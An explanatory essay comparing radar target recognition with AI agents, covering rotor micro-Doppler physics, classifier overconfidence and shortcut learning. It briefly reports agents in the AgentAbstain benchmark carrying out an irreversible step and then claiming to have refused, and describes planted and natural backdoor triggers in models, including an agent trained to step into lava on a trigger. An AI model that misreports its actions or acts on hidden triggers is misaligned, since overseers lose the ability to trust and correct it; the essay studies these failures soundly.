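# Spurious features that trigger irreversible actions: radar target recognition and AI agents

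## From a sensor signal to an action that cannot be undone

In automatic target recognition (ATR), a computer assigns a sensor return, most often a radar echo, to a type of object. Armed forces use it to tell an aircraft from a bird or a tank from a truck, and in some weapons the result leads to a shot within seconds. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to software, websites or machines. The two are built quite differently, but both turn an input into an action, sometimes with no person in between. Both can also respond to a real signal from the wrong source, as when the turning blades of a fan return much the same echo as a helicopter's rotor. Finding the mistake afterwards is of little use if the action is a missile launch or the deletion of a database.

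### How a radar weapon gets from echo to shot

*Chapter 1 Introduction* of a US naval weapons textbook, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), opens with an imagined engagement. A missile cruiser is on alert off a hostile coast when its receiver picks up a radar emission, and the ship's equipment compares it with stored radar parameters. The search radar then finds a faint return, which gives a position when combined with the emission's bearing. The emission matches an enemy attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles. Another radar plots the aircraft's course, speed and altitude. When the aircraft's radar switches from searching to following a single target, the officer on watch takes this as a sign of imminent attack, chooses a missile and authorises the launch. A fuze sets off the warhead close to the aircraft.

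The steps are detect, track, classify, decide and act. (The textbook puts classification before tracking, but the two overlap, and a track often helps to settle what the object is.)

*Radar Detection*, from the engineers' association IEEE, explains that a radar receiver compares the energy in each cell of range and angle with a threshold and reports a detection when the energy exceeds it. The background changes with weather and terrain, so many radars set the threshold from the average of the neighbouring cells. *Introduction to Radar Systems*, O'Donnell's course from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, shows that this method fails at the edge of a rain cloud. Some of the neighbouring cells there lie in clear air, so the average is too low and the rain sets off false detections. One remedy is to average the cells on each side separately and use the larger figure, though a second aircraft nearby can still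 raise the threshold and hide the first. Radar engineers use the term "clutter" for echoes from rain, ground, vegetation or buildings around the object of interest. The threshold separates echoes only by strength, so the classifier has to determine whether a strong echo came from the right object.

In the naval example, an officer weighs the evidence and gives the order. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a survey by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes weapons that, for a period after a user switches them on, can use force in response to sensor input without anyone approving the particular shot. Its early examples are the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns, which defend against incoming projectiles. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) adds that militaries generally reserve such systems for specific kinds of target and uncluttered surroundings, where their behaviour is largely predictable,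 and that an operator can change the rules or abort. Uncluttered surroundings keep most lookalikes away from the sensor, but this protection lasts only as long as the surroundings stay uncluttered.

### How an AI agent gets from text to command

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) describe an agent's working cycle as planning, acting, observing and re-planning. For comparison with the radar weapon, the agent's steps can be described as reading, interpreting, deciding and issuing a command.

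Suppose a user tells an agent to free some disk space. The agent reads a list of folders and finds one called "tmp_old". It infers from the name that the files are temporary, decides that the folder can go, and deletes it. But the folder held the only copy of last year's accounts, which somebody had put there during a move. The agent read the name correctly, and in most of the examples the model learned from, a name like that does go with disposable files.

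The comparison with radar is inexact in places. A radar weapon has separate stages that engineers can inspect one at a time, whereas in an agent one language model usually both interprets the input and decides what to do. An agent also repeats this cycle many times in a single task, and the result of each command becomes part of its next input, so an early misreading can affect every later step.

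People also take part in AI agents' decisions, to varying degrees. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of every action by default. According to Anthropic, users with fewer than 50 sessions let all actions through automatically about 20% of the time, and this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving actions to watching them, which is sensible for edits to a draft but not for deletions, because the interruption comes after the command.

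### Spurious features and triggers

A spurious feature is a property of the input that correlated with the right answer in the design or training data but does not make that answer right. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines a task as a mapping from input features to a target, where some of the features are relevant to solving the task as intended. Any correlation between the other features and the target is spurious, even a perfect one, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on such a correlation. The paper's running example is a classifier that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a model can score well in training by using the background, but it then misclassifies a landbird at a lake.

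The link between waterbirds and water exists in the world, so it would remain in a larger and fairer sample of pictures. Other links exist only in the data set. If every waterbird picture happens to carry a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does, such a sample would remove that link. The link between helicopters and rotor echoes is of the first kind, and fair sampling won't remove it because helicopters have turning blades.

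A spurious correlation can still be useful. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, and *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night. Changing the tide would not change the light, because both depend on the phase of the moon, but the relationship is stable and could be used. Steinmann and colleagues describe a related trap that fits the radar case more closely. If B causes C, one can often infer B from C, but the inference fails when something else produces C. A helicopter causes a rotating-blade echo, and a classifier infers the helicopter from the echo, which works until the radar detects another machine with blades.

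A trigger is a feature whose presence, with everything else unchanged, is enough to move a system from not acting to acting. Many spurious features are not triggers because they change a score too little to push it over the threshold for action. Many triggers are sound, such as smoke for a smoke alarm, but a trigger that is also spurious is dangerous.

### Noise, crafted inputs and planted backdoors

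Errors of this kind are easy to confuse with three better-known problems.

Random noise is energy that varies without pattern, such as the hiss of a receiver's own circuits. (The FAS textbook uses "noise" more broadly, for any energy that does not come from a target, including clutter.) Averaging reduces random noise rather well. According to O'Donnell, combining ten radar pulses with their phase intact improves the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold, or by 10 decibels, if the noise in each pulse is independent of the noise in the others. An echo from a real object does not meet that condition because it recurs from pulse to pulse, so the processing that suppresses noise can make the wrong object stand out more clearly.

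An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to cause an error. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes how attackers search for a change, often too small for a person to notice, that moves an image into a class of their choosing. Attackers can also hide instructions in material that a language model will read, which security researchers call prompt injection. Spurious features can cause errors without an attacker. Nobody intends a fan to mislead a radar or a folder name like "tmp_old" to mislead an agent, so a defence that looks for signs of tampering will find none.

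A backdoor needs an attacker who acts before the model is deployed. Typically, the attacker adds a pattern such as a small white square to some training images and gives those images a false label. The trained model behaves normally until the square appears. NIST notes that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, because users would otherwise grow suspicious.

Backdoors are the most closely related of the three. Steinmann and colleagues treat a backdoor trigger as a spurious feature that somebody has planted, and there is good evidence that training can produce the same thing without anyone planting it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao and colleagues, 2022) reports that models trained on clean data have natural counterparts to most kinds of injected backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the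 final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, similarly concludes that models often pick up "natural trojans" from shortcuts in their training data, for instance by always associating cows with grass.

Planted and accidental triggers differ in who controls them. An attacker picks a rare trigger and decides when to show it, but no one controls how often an accidental trigger appears, and it may be common. Reese and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem with backdoors they had planted in language models. When the trigger was an everyday phrase, it was harder to notice, but an innocent user might type it and set off the behaviour unknowingly. They also trained a simulated agent to cross a grid while avoiding lava, but rewarded it for stepping into the lava whenever five lava squares formed a cross. Lava squares were an ordinary part of the grid, and the cross could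 appear by chance. A deployed system with an accidental trigger is in a similar position, except that no one has a record of the pattern.

### False alarms, misses, confidence and base rates

GlobalSpec's *Detection and False-Alarm Probabilities* lists four possible outcomes of a threshold decision: correct detection, missed detection, false alarm and no action. A false alarm is a report of a target that isn't there, such as the gun's radar reporting a helicopter when the sky is empty. A miss is a failure to report a real target, such as an approaching helicopter. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. For a given sensor, the designer can only choose how to balance the two, and fear of missing an attack pushes that choice towards more false alarms.

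Confidence is the probability that a classifier gives to its own answer, for example "helicopter, 98%". It may not match how often the classifier is right. If a classifier gives 98% confidence to each of a hundred answers and only sixty are correct, its confidence is a poor basis for deciding whether to act.

The base rate is how common each class is among the objects the system encounters in use. Suppose one object in a thousand near a radar is a helicopter, and the classifier recognises 99% of helicopters and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Out of 100,000 objects, it will flag 99 of the 100 helicopters and 999 other objects. Only about one alarm in eleven is then genuine, even though the classifier is right about 99% of objects. The 1% false-alarm rate also holds only for the mix of other objects on which it was measured.

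### How far an action can be undone

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo with acceptable effort or expense. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and research on agents has moved toward treating it that way. *POLAR* (2026), which proposes a safety check for agents' commands, builds on earlier work that treats reversibility as a graded property. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five levels: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible.

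Firing a missile is among the least reversible actions. Some weapons let an operator abort during flight, but no one can undo the detonation. Deleting a file that has no backup is similarly irreversible if its contents were unique.

A sent message is harder to classify. Zhai and colleagues classify an email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberate delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if someone can delete the stored message, because the readers already know what it said. The stricter rule seems right for a message that leaks a password but excessive for one that gives the wrong meeting time.

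Deleting a file that has a backup is often easy to undo. Waghmare and Sufi require three things for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring can do damage. In their tests on edited files, putting back the whole saved copy always erased any later work by a colleague. A procedure that merged the versions kept the later work when it was in a separate paragraph, and stopped without undoing anything when both edits touched the same line. A command's name is therefore a fairly poor guide to what can be restored. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed browser tab that had held an unsaved plain-text draft, the draft came back in Chromium and Firefox, but in Safari the field was empty.

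Estimates of how often agents take irreversible actions are rough. Anthropic had its Claude model classify 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from late 2025 and early 2026. About 0.8% of them, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Some of the actions may also have been simulations.

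Better models do not directly make actions easier to undo. Zhai and colleagues distinguish an agent's working memory, which an operator can always restore to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which may not be reversible. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, some agents carried out the irreversible step and then claimed to have refused. To prevent harm, a safeguard has to work before the command is sent.

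A low confidence score could do that, by holding back the shot or sending a question to a person. This fails if the system is wrong and highly confident, so it matters a great deal what makes the system confident in such errors. Testing could also do it, at least for known lookalikes. An engineer who suspects that fans are a lookalike can place one in front of the radar. It is much less clear how anyone can test for a trigger that nobody has thought of.

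## How rotating blades appear in a radar echo

Most of a fan's radar echo is predictable from physics, without an experiment. The same equation describes the echoes of a helicopter rotor and a fan. The numbers in it are very different for each, but a working radar often can't measure them well enough to tell the two apart.

### From speed to frequency

A radar wave that travels to an object at distance r and back covers a path of 2r, or 2r/λ wavelengths, where λ is the length of one wave. If the object approaches at speed v, the path shrinks by 2v metres every second. The receiver therefore collects 2v/λ more waves each second than it would from an object at rest. This surplus is the Doppler shift:

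f = 2v/λ

The Doppler shift is positive for an approaching object and negative for a receding one. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (Khawaja, Ezuma and colleagues, 2022) gives its general form as 2v cos α/λ, where v is the object's speed, λ is the radar's wavelength, and α is the angle between the object's direction of travel and the radar's line of sight. Only motion along the line of sight contributes to the shift. At 10 GHz the wavelength is 3 cm, so each metre per second of approach adds about 67 hertz (Hz, cycles per second).

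Now suppose the object stays put but has a blade of length L, turning at ω radians per second. *Sensing with OFDM Waveform at mmWave Band*, a paper on detecting objects with communication signals, works through this case for an ordinary fan. *Sensing with OFDM Waveform at mmWave Band based on Micro-Doppler Analysis* (2023) treats the fan as five reflecting points, one for each of four blades and a stronger one for the centre. At long range, and with the radar in the plane of the blades, the distance to a blade tip is very nearly r₀ + L cos(ωt + φ), where r₀ is the distance to the centre and φ is the blade's starting angle. The rate at which this distance shrinks is the tip's speed towards the radar, and putting that speed into the Doppler formula gives

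f(t) = (2ωL/λ) sin(ωt + φ)

The Doppler shift from a blade's tip swings back and forth once per turn. Its largest value is 2ωL/λ, where ω is the rotation rate, L is the blade's length and λ is the radar's wavelength. This is the ordinary Doppler formula applied to the tip, which moves at speed ωL. Points nearer the hub move more slowly, so one blade produces every shift from zero up to the tip's. Engineers call these shifts from moving parts micro-Doppler. *Securing Your Airspace*, a paper on drone detection, cites an experiment in which 34 cm propeller blades gave twice the Doppler response of 17 cm blades at the same rotation rate.

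The radar is rarely in the plane of the blades. For a horizontal rotor at an elevation angle β above the radar, the maximum Doppler shift falls to (2ωL/λ) cos β. It is halved at 60 degrees and zero from directly underneath. The blades of a fan in a wall turn in a vertical plane, so a radar edge-on to them measures the full shift, while one facing the fan measures almost none.

The direction in which the blades move relative to the signal's path can greatly affect the frequency shift. In *Characterization of Helicopter Rotor Blade Modulation in UHF and Microwave Bands*, Keusgen, Schultze and colleagues (2026) placed a transmitter on the ground beside a helicopter and a receiver on a 40-metre tower, so that the signal passed up through the turning blades. For a Tiger attack helicopter at 27.1 GHz, a reflecting blade tip could in theory shift the signal by 40.1 kHz. The measured root-mean-square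 spread was only 58.9 Hz, which they attributed to the blades moving mostly across the signal's path. They measured a one-way radio link, not a radar echo, so the figure itself doesn't apply to radar.

### Blade flashes

A blade returns little energy for most of each turn, because echoes from different points along it travel different distances and largely cancel. When the blade is perpendicular to the line of sight, all its points are at nearly the same distance from the radar, so their echoes add up to a short, strong burst called a blade flash. The tip is then moving straight towards or away from the radar, so the burst covers the whole range of Doppler shifts.

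Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Radar Detection of Helicopters at low SNR using Time-Frequency Transforms*, studied flashes from two helicopters, a Bell 206 and an AS350 Squirrel, that hovered in front of an Australian defence research radar at 9.5 GHz. They model the blade as a flat rectangular plate whose reflecting strength is

σ = A sinc²((2πL/λ) sin θ) cos² θ

Here sinc(x) means sin(x)/x, θ is the blade's angle away from square-on, and A depends on the material. For the Bell's 5-metre blade, the main peak is only 0.16 degrees wide at half strength. The rotor turned at 41 radians per second, so the blade swept through that peak in about 0.07 milliseconds. The usable flash lasted longer, about half a millisecond, because weaker peaks on either side add energy.

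In this model the width of the peak is proportional to λ/L. Dividing the width by the rotation rate ω gives the duration of the flash, which is proportional to λ/(ωL). Since ωL is the speed of the blade tip, the duration depends only on tip speed for a given radar. A faster tip makes the flash shorter in time and wider in frequency.

Each blade gives one approaching flash and one receding flash per turn, so a rotor with N blades and f turns per second gives N × f of each per second. The approaching and receding flashes coincide if the number of blades is even, because a receding blade is always opposite the approaching one, and alternate if it is odd. The Australian recordings contain both patterns. For the two-blade Bell, the strongest approaching and receding flashes came 0.4 milliseconds apart, at 38.7 and 39.1 milliseconds. The three-blade Squirrel gave approaching flashes at 0.2 and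 51.8 milliseconds, with a receding one about halfway between.

In a longer recording, the regular flashes become a row of evenly spaced lines in the frequency spectrum. *Bistatic Micro-Doppler Analysis of a Vertical Takeoff and Landing (VTOL) Drone* (2025) gives the spacing as the number of blades times the rotation rate, and describes a central peak from the parts of the drone that do not move. Keusgen and colleagues found spacings that match this rule: 18.5 Hz for the six-blade CH-53 transport helicopter, 21.8 Hz for the four-blade Tiger and 42.5 Hz for a small three-blade unmanned helicopter.

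The repetition rate doesn't depend on the radar's wavelength, but the width of the spread does. In *Drone Carry-on Weight and Wind Flow Assessment via Micro-Doppler Analysis*, Vovchuk, Torgovitsky and colleagues (2025) measured a small hovering drone at six radar frequencies between 2 and 10 GHz, and its blade line did not move as the radar's frequency changed. At 302 MHz, where the wavelength is about a metre, Keusgen and colleagues found hardly any Doppler effect from the rotors.

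### A helicopter and a fan at 10 GHz

The UH-1H helicopter, or Huey, has a two-blade main rotor. *Fuel Conservation Evaluation of U.S. Army Helicopters, Part 3 UH-1H Flight Testing* (Stellar, Underwood and Dominick, 1982) lists a rotor diameter of 48 feet and a normal speed of 324 rpm. The radius is therefore 7.3 metres and the rotor makes 5.4 turns a second, or 33.9 radians a second, so the blade tips move at 248 metres per second. This agrees with the 814.3 feet per second that the same study gives for a hover. At a wavelength of 3 cm, the maximum Doppler shift is 2 × 248/0.03, or about 16.5 kHz. Two blades at 5.4 turns a second produce about 11 flashes a second.

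For comparison, take a four-blade ventilation fan with a radius of 0.3 metres, turning at 1,200 rpm. It makes 20 turns a second, or 126 radians a second, so its tip speed is about 38 metres per second. The maximum Doppler shift is about 2.5 kHz, and the blades produce 80 flashes a second.

A hovering helicopter and a fan produce echoes with the same structure. The helicopter's fuselage and the fan's housing stand still, so each gives a strong peak at zero shift. The blades approach on one side of the hub and recede on the other, which adds periodic sidebands above and below zero. *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) describes the same pattern for small drones, with a dominant peak from the body and symmetric side peaks from the blades.

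The rotor's echo differs from the fan's in scale. Its shifts reach 6.6 times as far, but its flashes are about a seventh as frequent. The width of the spread is a better guide to a helicopter than the flash rate, because tip speed varies little from one helicopter to another. Keusgen and colleagues measured rotors with radii from 1.8 to 11 metres, and the tip speeds ranged only from 159 to 223 metres per second. Larger rotors turn more slowly because designers try to keep the tips below the speed of sound. The Huey's advancing tip reaches 312 metres per second at full forward speed, about 92% of the speed of sound at sea level. The fan would have to turn at about 7,900 rpm to match the tip speed of a hovering Huey.

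The Huey also has a tail rotor. The dimensions and gear ratio that Stellar and colleagues list imply that its tips move at 224 metres per second and its two blades give about 55 flashes a second. An ordinary fan has no second set of blades, so finding both rotors would be good evidence of a helicopter. But a radar that picked up only the tail rotor would measure a flash rate much closer to the fan's.

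### How the difference disappears

A pulsed radar measures the echo's phase (its position in the wave cycle) once per pulse. If the phase moves by more than half a cycle between pulses, the measurements fit several Doppler shifts equally well. This effect, called aliasing, can also make wagon wheels on film seem to turn backwards. At 10,000 pulses a second, only shifts between −5 and +5 kHz are unambiguous, and a larger shift appears at a false value within that range, off by a multiple of 10 kHz.

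The Huey's fastest approaching echo, at +16.5 kHz, therefore appears at −3.5 kHz, the frequency of an object receding at about 50 metres per second. The rotor's echo is 33 kHz wide, so when folded into the 10 kHz band it covers the band more than three times over. The fan's echo stays between −2.5 and +2.5 kHz.

At this pulse rate the two still differ, because the rotor fills the band and the fan fills half of it. But a fan with a tip speed of 75 metres per second would also fill the band. At 5,000 pulses a second the original fan would fill it too, and the width of the spread would no longer distinguish tips moving at 38 metres per second from tips moving at 248.

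The radar could solve this by sending at least 33,000 pulses a second, enough to measure the rotor's whole spread. But an echo from more than about 4.5 km away would then arrive after the next pulse had left, making its distance ambiguous. At 10,000 pulses a second, the limit is 15 km. The Australian radar used 66,700 pulses a second, which is fine for a trial against helicopters at known positions but awkward for searching the sky.

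A search radar may also observe an object too briefly to catch a flash from its blades. An antenna that turns once every four seconds with a beam two degrees wide illuminates an object for about 22 milliseconds on each pass. The Huey's main rotor flashes every 93 milliseconds, so about three passes in four contain no flash from it. The fan flashes every 12.5 milliseconds, so every pass contains at least one flash. A search radar can therefore pick up blade flashes more reliably from a fan than from a helicopter.

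*Near out-of-distribution detection for low-resolution radar micro-Doppler signatures* (2022) deals with radars of this kind, which can devote few pulses to each direction. It simulates targets with one, two, four or six blades and records them in bursts of 64 pulses. At 10,000 pulses a second, such a burst would last 6.4 milliseconds and could separate only frequencies at least about 156 Hz apart. It could not separate the fan's lines, which are 80 Hz apart, or the rotor's, which are much closer together. The simulation also keeps the blades' Doppler shifts within the unambiguous range, so its targets are easier than a real rotor would be at a low pulse rate.

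Nguyen and colleagues found that their method worked with shorter recordings, as long as they contained at least one flash. One flash is enough to detect blades, but a system that acts on it can't check the repetition rate, which takes two flashes to measure. A system that waits for a second flash will miss many helicopters during a quick scan.

Nguyen and colleagues measured a flash's width as the range of frequencies where it stood clear of the noise, so a weaker echo gives a narrower apparent spread and a lower apparent tip speed. They added artificial noise to their recordings to find where detection failed. With settings matched to the blades, they detected the Bell's flashes about 60% of the time when the noise was some 250 times stronger than the blade signal averaged over a turn (−24 decibels). They report the same figure for the Squirrel in their summary, but in their discussion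 they put its detection near zero at that noise level when it was nose-on to the radar. Detection evidently depends on the viewing angle as well as the noise.

Vovchuk and colleagues flew a DJI Mini 2 drone in a chamber lined to absorb stray reflections. Even without outside interference, only one blade line was strong enough to observe. Noise hid the rest of the row, which would have shown how far the spread reached. Near 10 GHz, a common band for surveillance, they could barely detect the blades.

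A detection rule can also discard the difference between a fan and a helicopter rotor, even when the data are good. To decide whether a burst is a blade flash, Nguyen and colleagues divide its centre frequency by its width and accept any result below 1.5. A blade's echo starts near zero, so its centre lies at about half its width and the ratio is about 0.5, which is what they measured for the Bell. The fan's ratio would also be about 0.5, because it doesn't depend on how high the frequencies are. An earlier step, which blanks out low frequencies to remove the rotor hub's echo, might still exclude the fan. In the Squirrel example, the detected flash begins at around 3 kHz, just above the fan's maximum, so a somewhat faster fan would get past this step.

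### Why designers use blades anyway

Radars separate aircraft from the ground mainly by speed, but when a helicopter hovers, only its blades move fast. Its fuselage returns an echo with zero Doppler shift, as the ground does. Nguyen and colleagues note that the fuselage can therefore be lost in the ground clutter, and that a slow-moving helicopter can be mistaken for a ground vehicle.

Gong, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction to Drone Detection Radar with Emphasis on Automatic Target Recognition*, describe a similar difficulty with small drones. Older air-defence radars filter out slow objects to avoid constant false alarms from birds and clouds, and this filter also discards drones. The paper lists 17 commercial drone radars, and the manufacturers' own material names micro-Doppler as a possible identification feature for 13 of them.

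Chen (2001), in *Radar signatures of rotor blades*, proposed using rotor modulation to complement existing methods of recognition, which is a reasonable use. Rotor modulation distinguishes a helicopter from a hillside, but not from another machine with rotating blades. In the 1980s, for example, a US anti-aircraft gun reportedly reacted to a latrine fan.

Researchers sometimes claim more for the feature than their comparisons support. In *Micro-UAV Detection with a Low-Grazing Angle Millimeter Wave Radar*, Ezuma, Ozdemir and colleagues (2019) call a drone's micro-Doppler signature "unique", but they compared it with a walking man and a simulated toy helicopter, not with a fan or any other fixed machine. Their 24 GHz radar also sent only 1,000 pulses a second, so the signal from any part moving towards or away from it faster than about 3 metres per second was aliased. The drone may well have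 looked different from the man, but the test gives no reason to think its signature was unique.

### Birds, drones, jet engines and wind turbines

Doppler spread and repetition rate also describe the echoes of other moving objects, such as birds. Rahman and Robertson (2018), in *Radar micro-Doppler signatures of drones and birds at K-band and W-band*, measured three drone models and four bird species at 24 and 94 GHz, and could distinguish propellers from wingbeats at both frequencies. A bird's wing moves slowly and reverses direction with each stroke, so its echo has a narrow spread and a low repetition rate.

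*Second-Order Characterization of Micro Doppler Radar Signatures of Drone Swarms* (Westerkam, Damkjær and colleagues, 2025) models a two-blade drone propeller with 21 cm blades turning at 523 radians per second. *Bending-Aware Spectrogram Correlation for W-Band Quadcopter Detection* gives a smaller example, a 67 mm blade turning 95 times a second.

The table lists these with the helicopters and the fan. All shifts are maximum values for a 3 cm wavelength, with the radar in the plane of rotation or wingbeat, and exclude motion of the body. The bird, jet engine and wind turbine are worked examples with plausible values: a 0.4-metre wing beating five times a second through 90 degrees, a 30-blade compressor stage of 0.3 metres radius at 10,000 rpm, and three 50-metre blades at 15 rpm. The smaller drone's rate assumes two blades per propeller.

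| Object | Tip speed (m/s) | Maximum shift (kHz) | Repetitions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine compressor | 314 | 21 | 5,000 |
| UH-1H main rotor | 248 | 16.5 | 11 |
| UH-1H tail rotor | 224 | 15 | 55 |
| Tiger main rotor | 223 | 14.8 | 22 |
| CH-53 main rotor | 213 | 14.2 | 18.5 |
| Small unmanned helicopter | 159 | 10.6 | 42.5 |
| Drone, 21 cm blades | 110 | 7.3 | 166 |
| Wind turbine | 79 | 5.2 | 0.75 |
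| Drone, 67 mm blades | 40 | 2.7 | 190 |
| Ventilation fan | 38 | 2.5 | 80 |
| Bird's wing | 10 | 0.7 | 5 |

Jet engines are the easiest to separate from helicopters if the radar can measure the repetition rate, because a compressor has many blades and turns very fast. But the radar needs a line of sight into the engine's intake, and at 10,000 pulses a second even the first spectral line is right at the edge of the unambiguous band.

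A wind turbine is harder to tell from a helicopter. Its blade tips move much more slowly, but at 10,000 pulses a second its Doppler spread also fills the whole band. More than a second passes between one approaching flash and the next, so a brief look will contain one flash at most. A turbine and a hovering helicopter can then both appear as a stationary body with a single flash across all measurable shifts. Turbines cause false tracks on radars in service, partly because their echoes are large.

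The fan and the smaller drone are the closest match in the table. Their shifts are nearly equal, and an ordinary change to the fan's design would remove the difference in repetition rate. A four-blade extractor fan with a radius of 13 cm, on a mains motor running at 2,850 rpm, has a tip speed of about 40 metres per second and gives 190 flashes a second. The drone has the same figures, so a radar could not tell the two apart by these measurements, even with a faster pulse rate, a longer look or a stronger echo.

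The drone has several propellers, and they don't always turn at the same speed. In a wind tunnel, Vovchuk and colleagues found that a drone leaning into the wind ran its front and rear propellers at different rates. Its single blade line split into two, and the gap between them grew by about 16 Hz for each metre per second of wind. In still air there was almost no split. Recognizing a hovering drone by radar on a calm day would therefore require other evidence, such as whether the object ever changes position.

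## Why a classifier can be sure about something it has never seen

Suppose a radar classifier must label every echo as a helicopter, a jet aircraft or a bird, and it receives the echo of a ventilation fan. None of the labels is right, but it may well choose "helicopter" with 99% confidence. This can happen even when the classifier works as its designers intended, because of how it computes confidence and because its training examples don't determine its output for unfamiliar echoes.

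### From scores to probabilities

A neural network that classifies inputs first computes a score for each class, which can be any number. It then converts the scores to probabilities with a function known as softmax. For three classes with scores s₁, s₂ and s₃, the probability of the first is

p₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃))

where exp(s) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. Scores of 4 for helicopter, 1 for jet and 0 for bird become 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by the total gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

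The division makes the probabilities add up to one for any input. A closed-set classifier, which must choose from a fixed list, has no term in the sum for an object that isn't on the list. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on recognising unknown classes, writes the output as p(y | x, y ∈ C), the probability of class y given the input x and assuming the right answer is among the known classes C. A fan isn't in C, so the 93.6% has no useful meaning.

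Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Subtracting 10 from every score in the example leaves the probabilities unchanged. Low scores for all three classes might have been a sign that none of them fits, but the division removes it.

The same flaw affects systems that identify radio transmitters by small quirks in their signals. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025) points out that a closed-set classifier will label an attacker's transmitter as the legitimate device with the closest features, and so let the attacker in.

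### Two classes and an input that fits neither

A small example with exact numbers separates this problem from any weakness of neural networks. Let a sensor measure one quantity, x. In the first class x has a normal distribution with mean −1, in the second a normal distribution with mean +1, and both have variance 1. The classes are equally common. The log-odds in favour of the second class are the difference between the logarithms of the two densities:

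(x + 1)²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = 2x

At x = 6 the log-odds are 12, so the second class is e¹² (about 163,000) times as probable as the first. The classifier reports the second class with 99.9994% confidence.

But x = 6 is five standard deviations from the second class's mean. Only about one member in 3.5 million lies that far out, so a faulty sensor or an object of some third kind would usually be a better explanation. The classifier picks the second class only because the first fits even worse, with a mean seven standard deviations away. It is much less confident at x = 1, the second class's most typical value, where the log-odds are only 2 and the confidence is 88%.

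This kind of confidence only compares the classes with one another, so it cannot show whether any of them fits the input.

### Confidence far from the training data

Many neural networks behave like linear functions, such as 2x, when an input is far enough from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for networks built from ReLU units in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise.

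For any input, each unit is either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The patterns divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves it cannot re-enter it.

As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the point αx moves outwards in a straight line. It can't return to a region it has left, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves. In that region, the score of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ·x is the weighted sum of the inputs for that class and aₖ is the constant. The class with the largest vₖ·x eventually outscores the others by a margin that grows linearly with α, so the probability that softmax gives it approaches 100%.

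The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the final region and that inputs can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues call the first condition very weak. The second matters more, because pixel values have a maximum. They therefore took images of random noise and looked for the smallest factor by which they could multiply the pixel values to produce 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they cut the pixel values back to the valid range, each of four ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images.

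In radar, moving an object closer scales up the classifier's input. Echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, so halving the distance quadruples the echo's amplitude. Unless the software normalizes the amplitude first, moving an unknown object closer could by itself make the classifier more confident.

Hein and colleagues also trained networks to spread their probability evenly over the classes when the input was noise. In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, this reduced the mean confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest possible value. But on photographs of objects from a different collection, which are more realistic inputs than noise, the mean confidence stayed at 76.4%.

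Another approach is to treat the network's weights as uncertain instead of fixed. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that, with two classes, this keeps confidence far from the data below a limit of less than 100%. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) notes that such networks can still be too confident there, and adds a term that makes them maximally uncertain at great distances. This is at least a theoretical solution for inputs far from the data, but it doesn't help much with a fan, whose echo is close to a rotor's.

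### Shortcuts that training error cannot reveal

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show why standard tests can fail to expose a shortcut. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its performance fell to random guessing when the position no longer matched the shape, because the network had learned the positions.

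At least three rules solve the original task: shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). A person would call shape the intended rule, but nothing in the training pictures marks it as such. All three rules give the same answers on pictures from the same source, including a randomly held-out test set.

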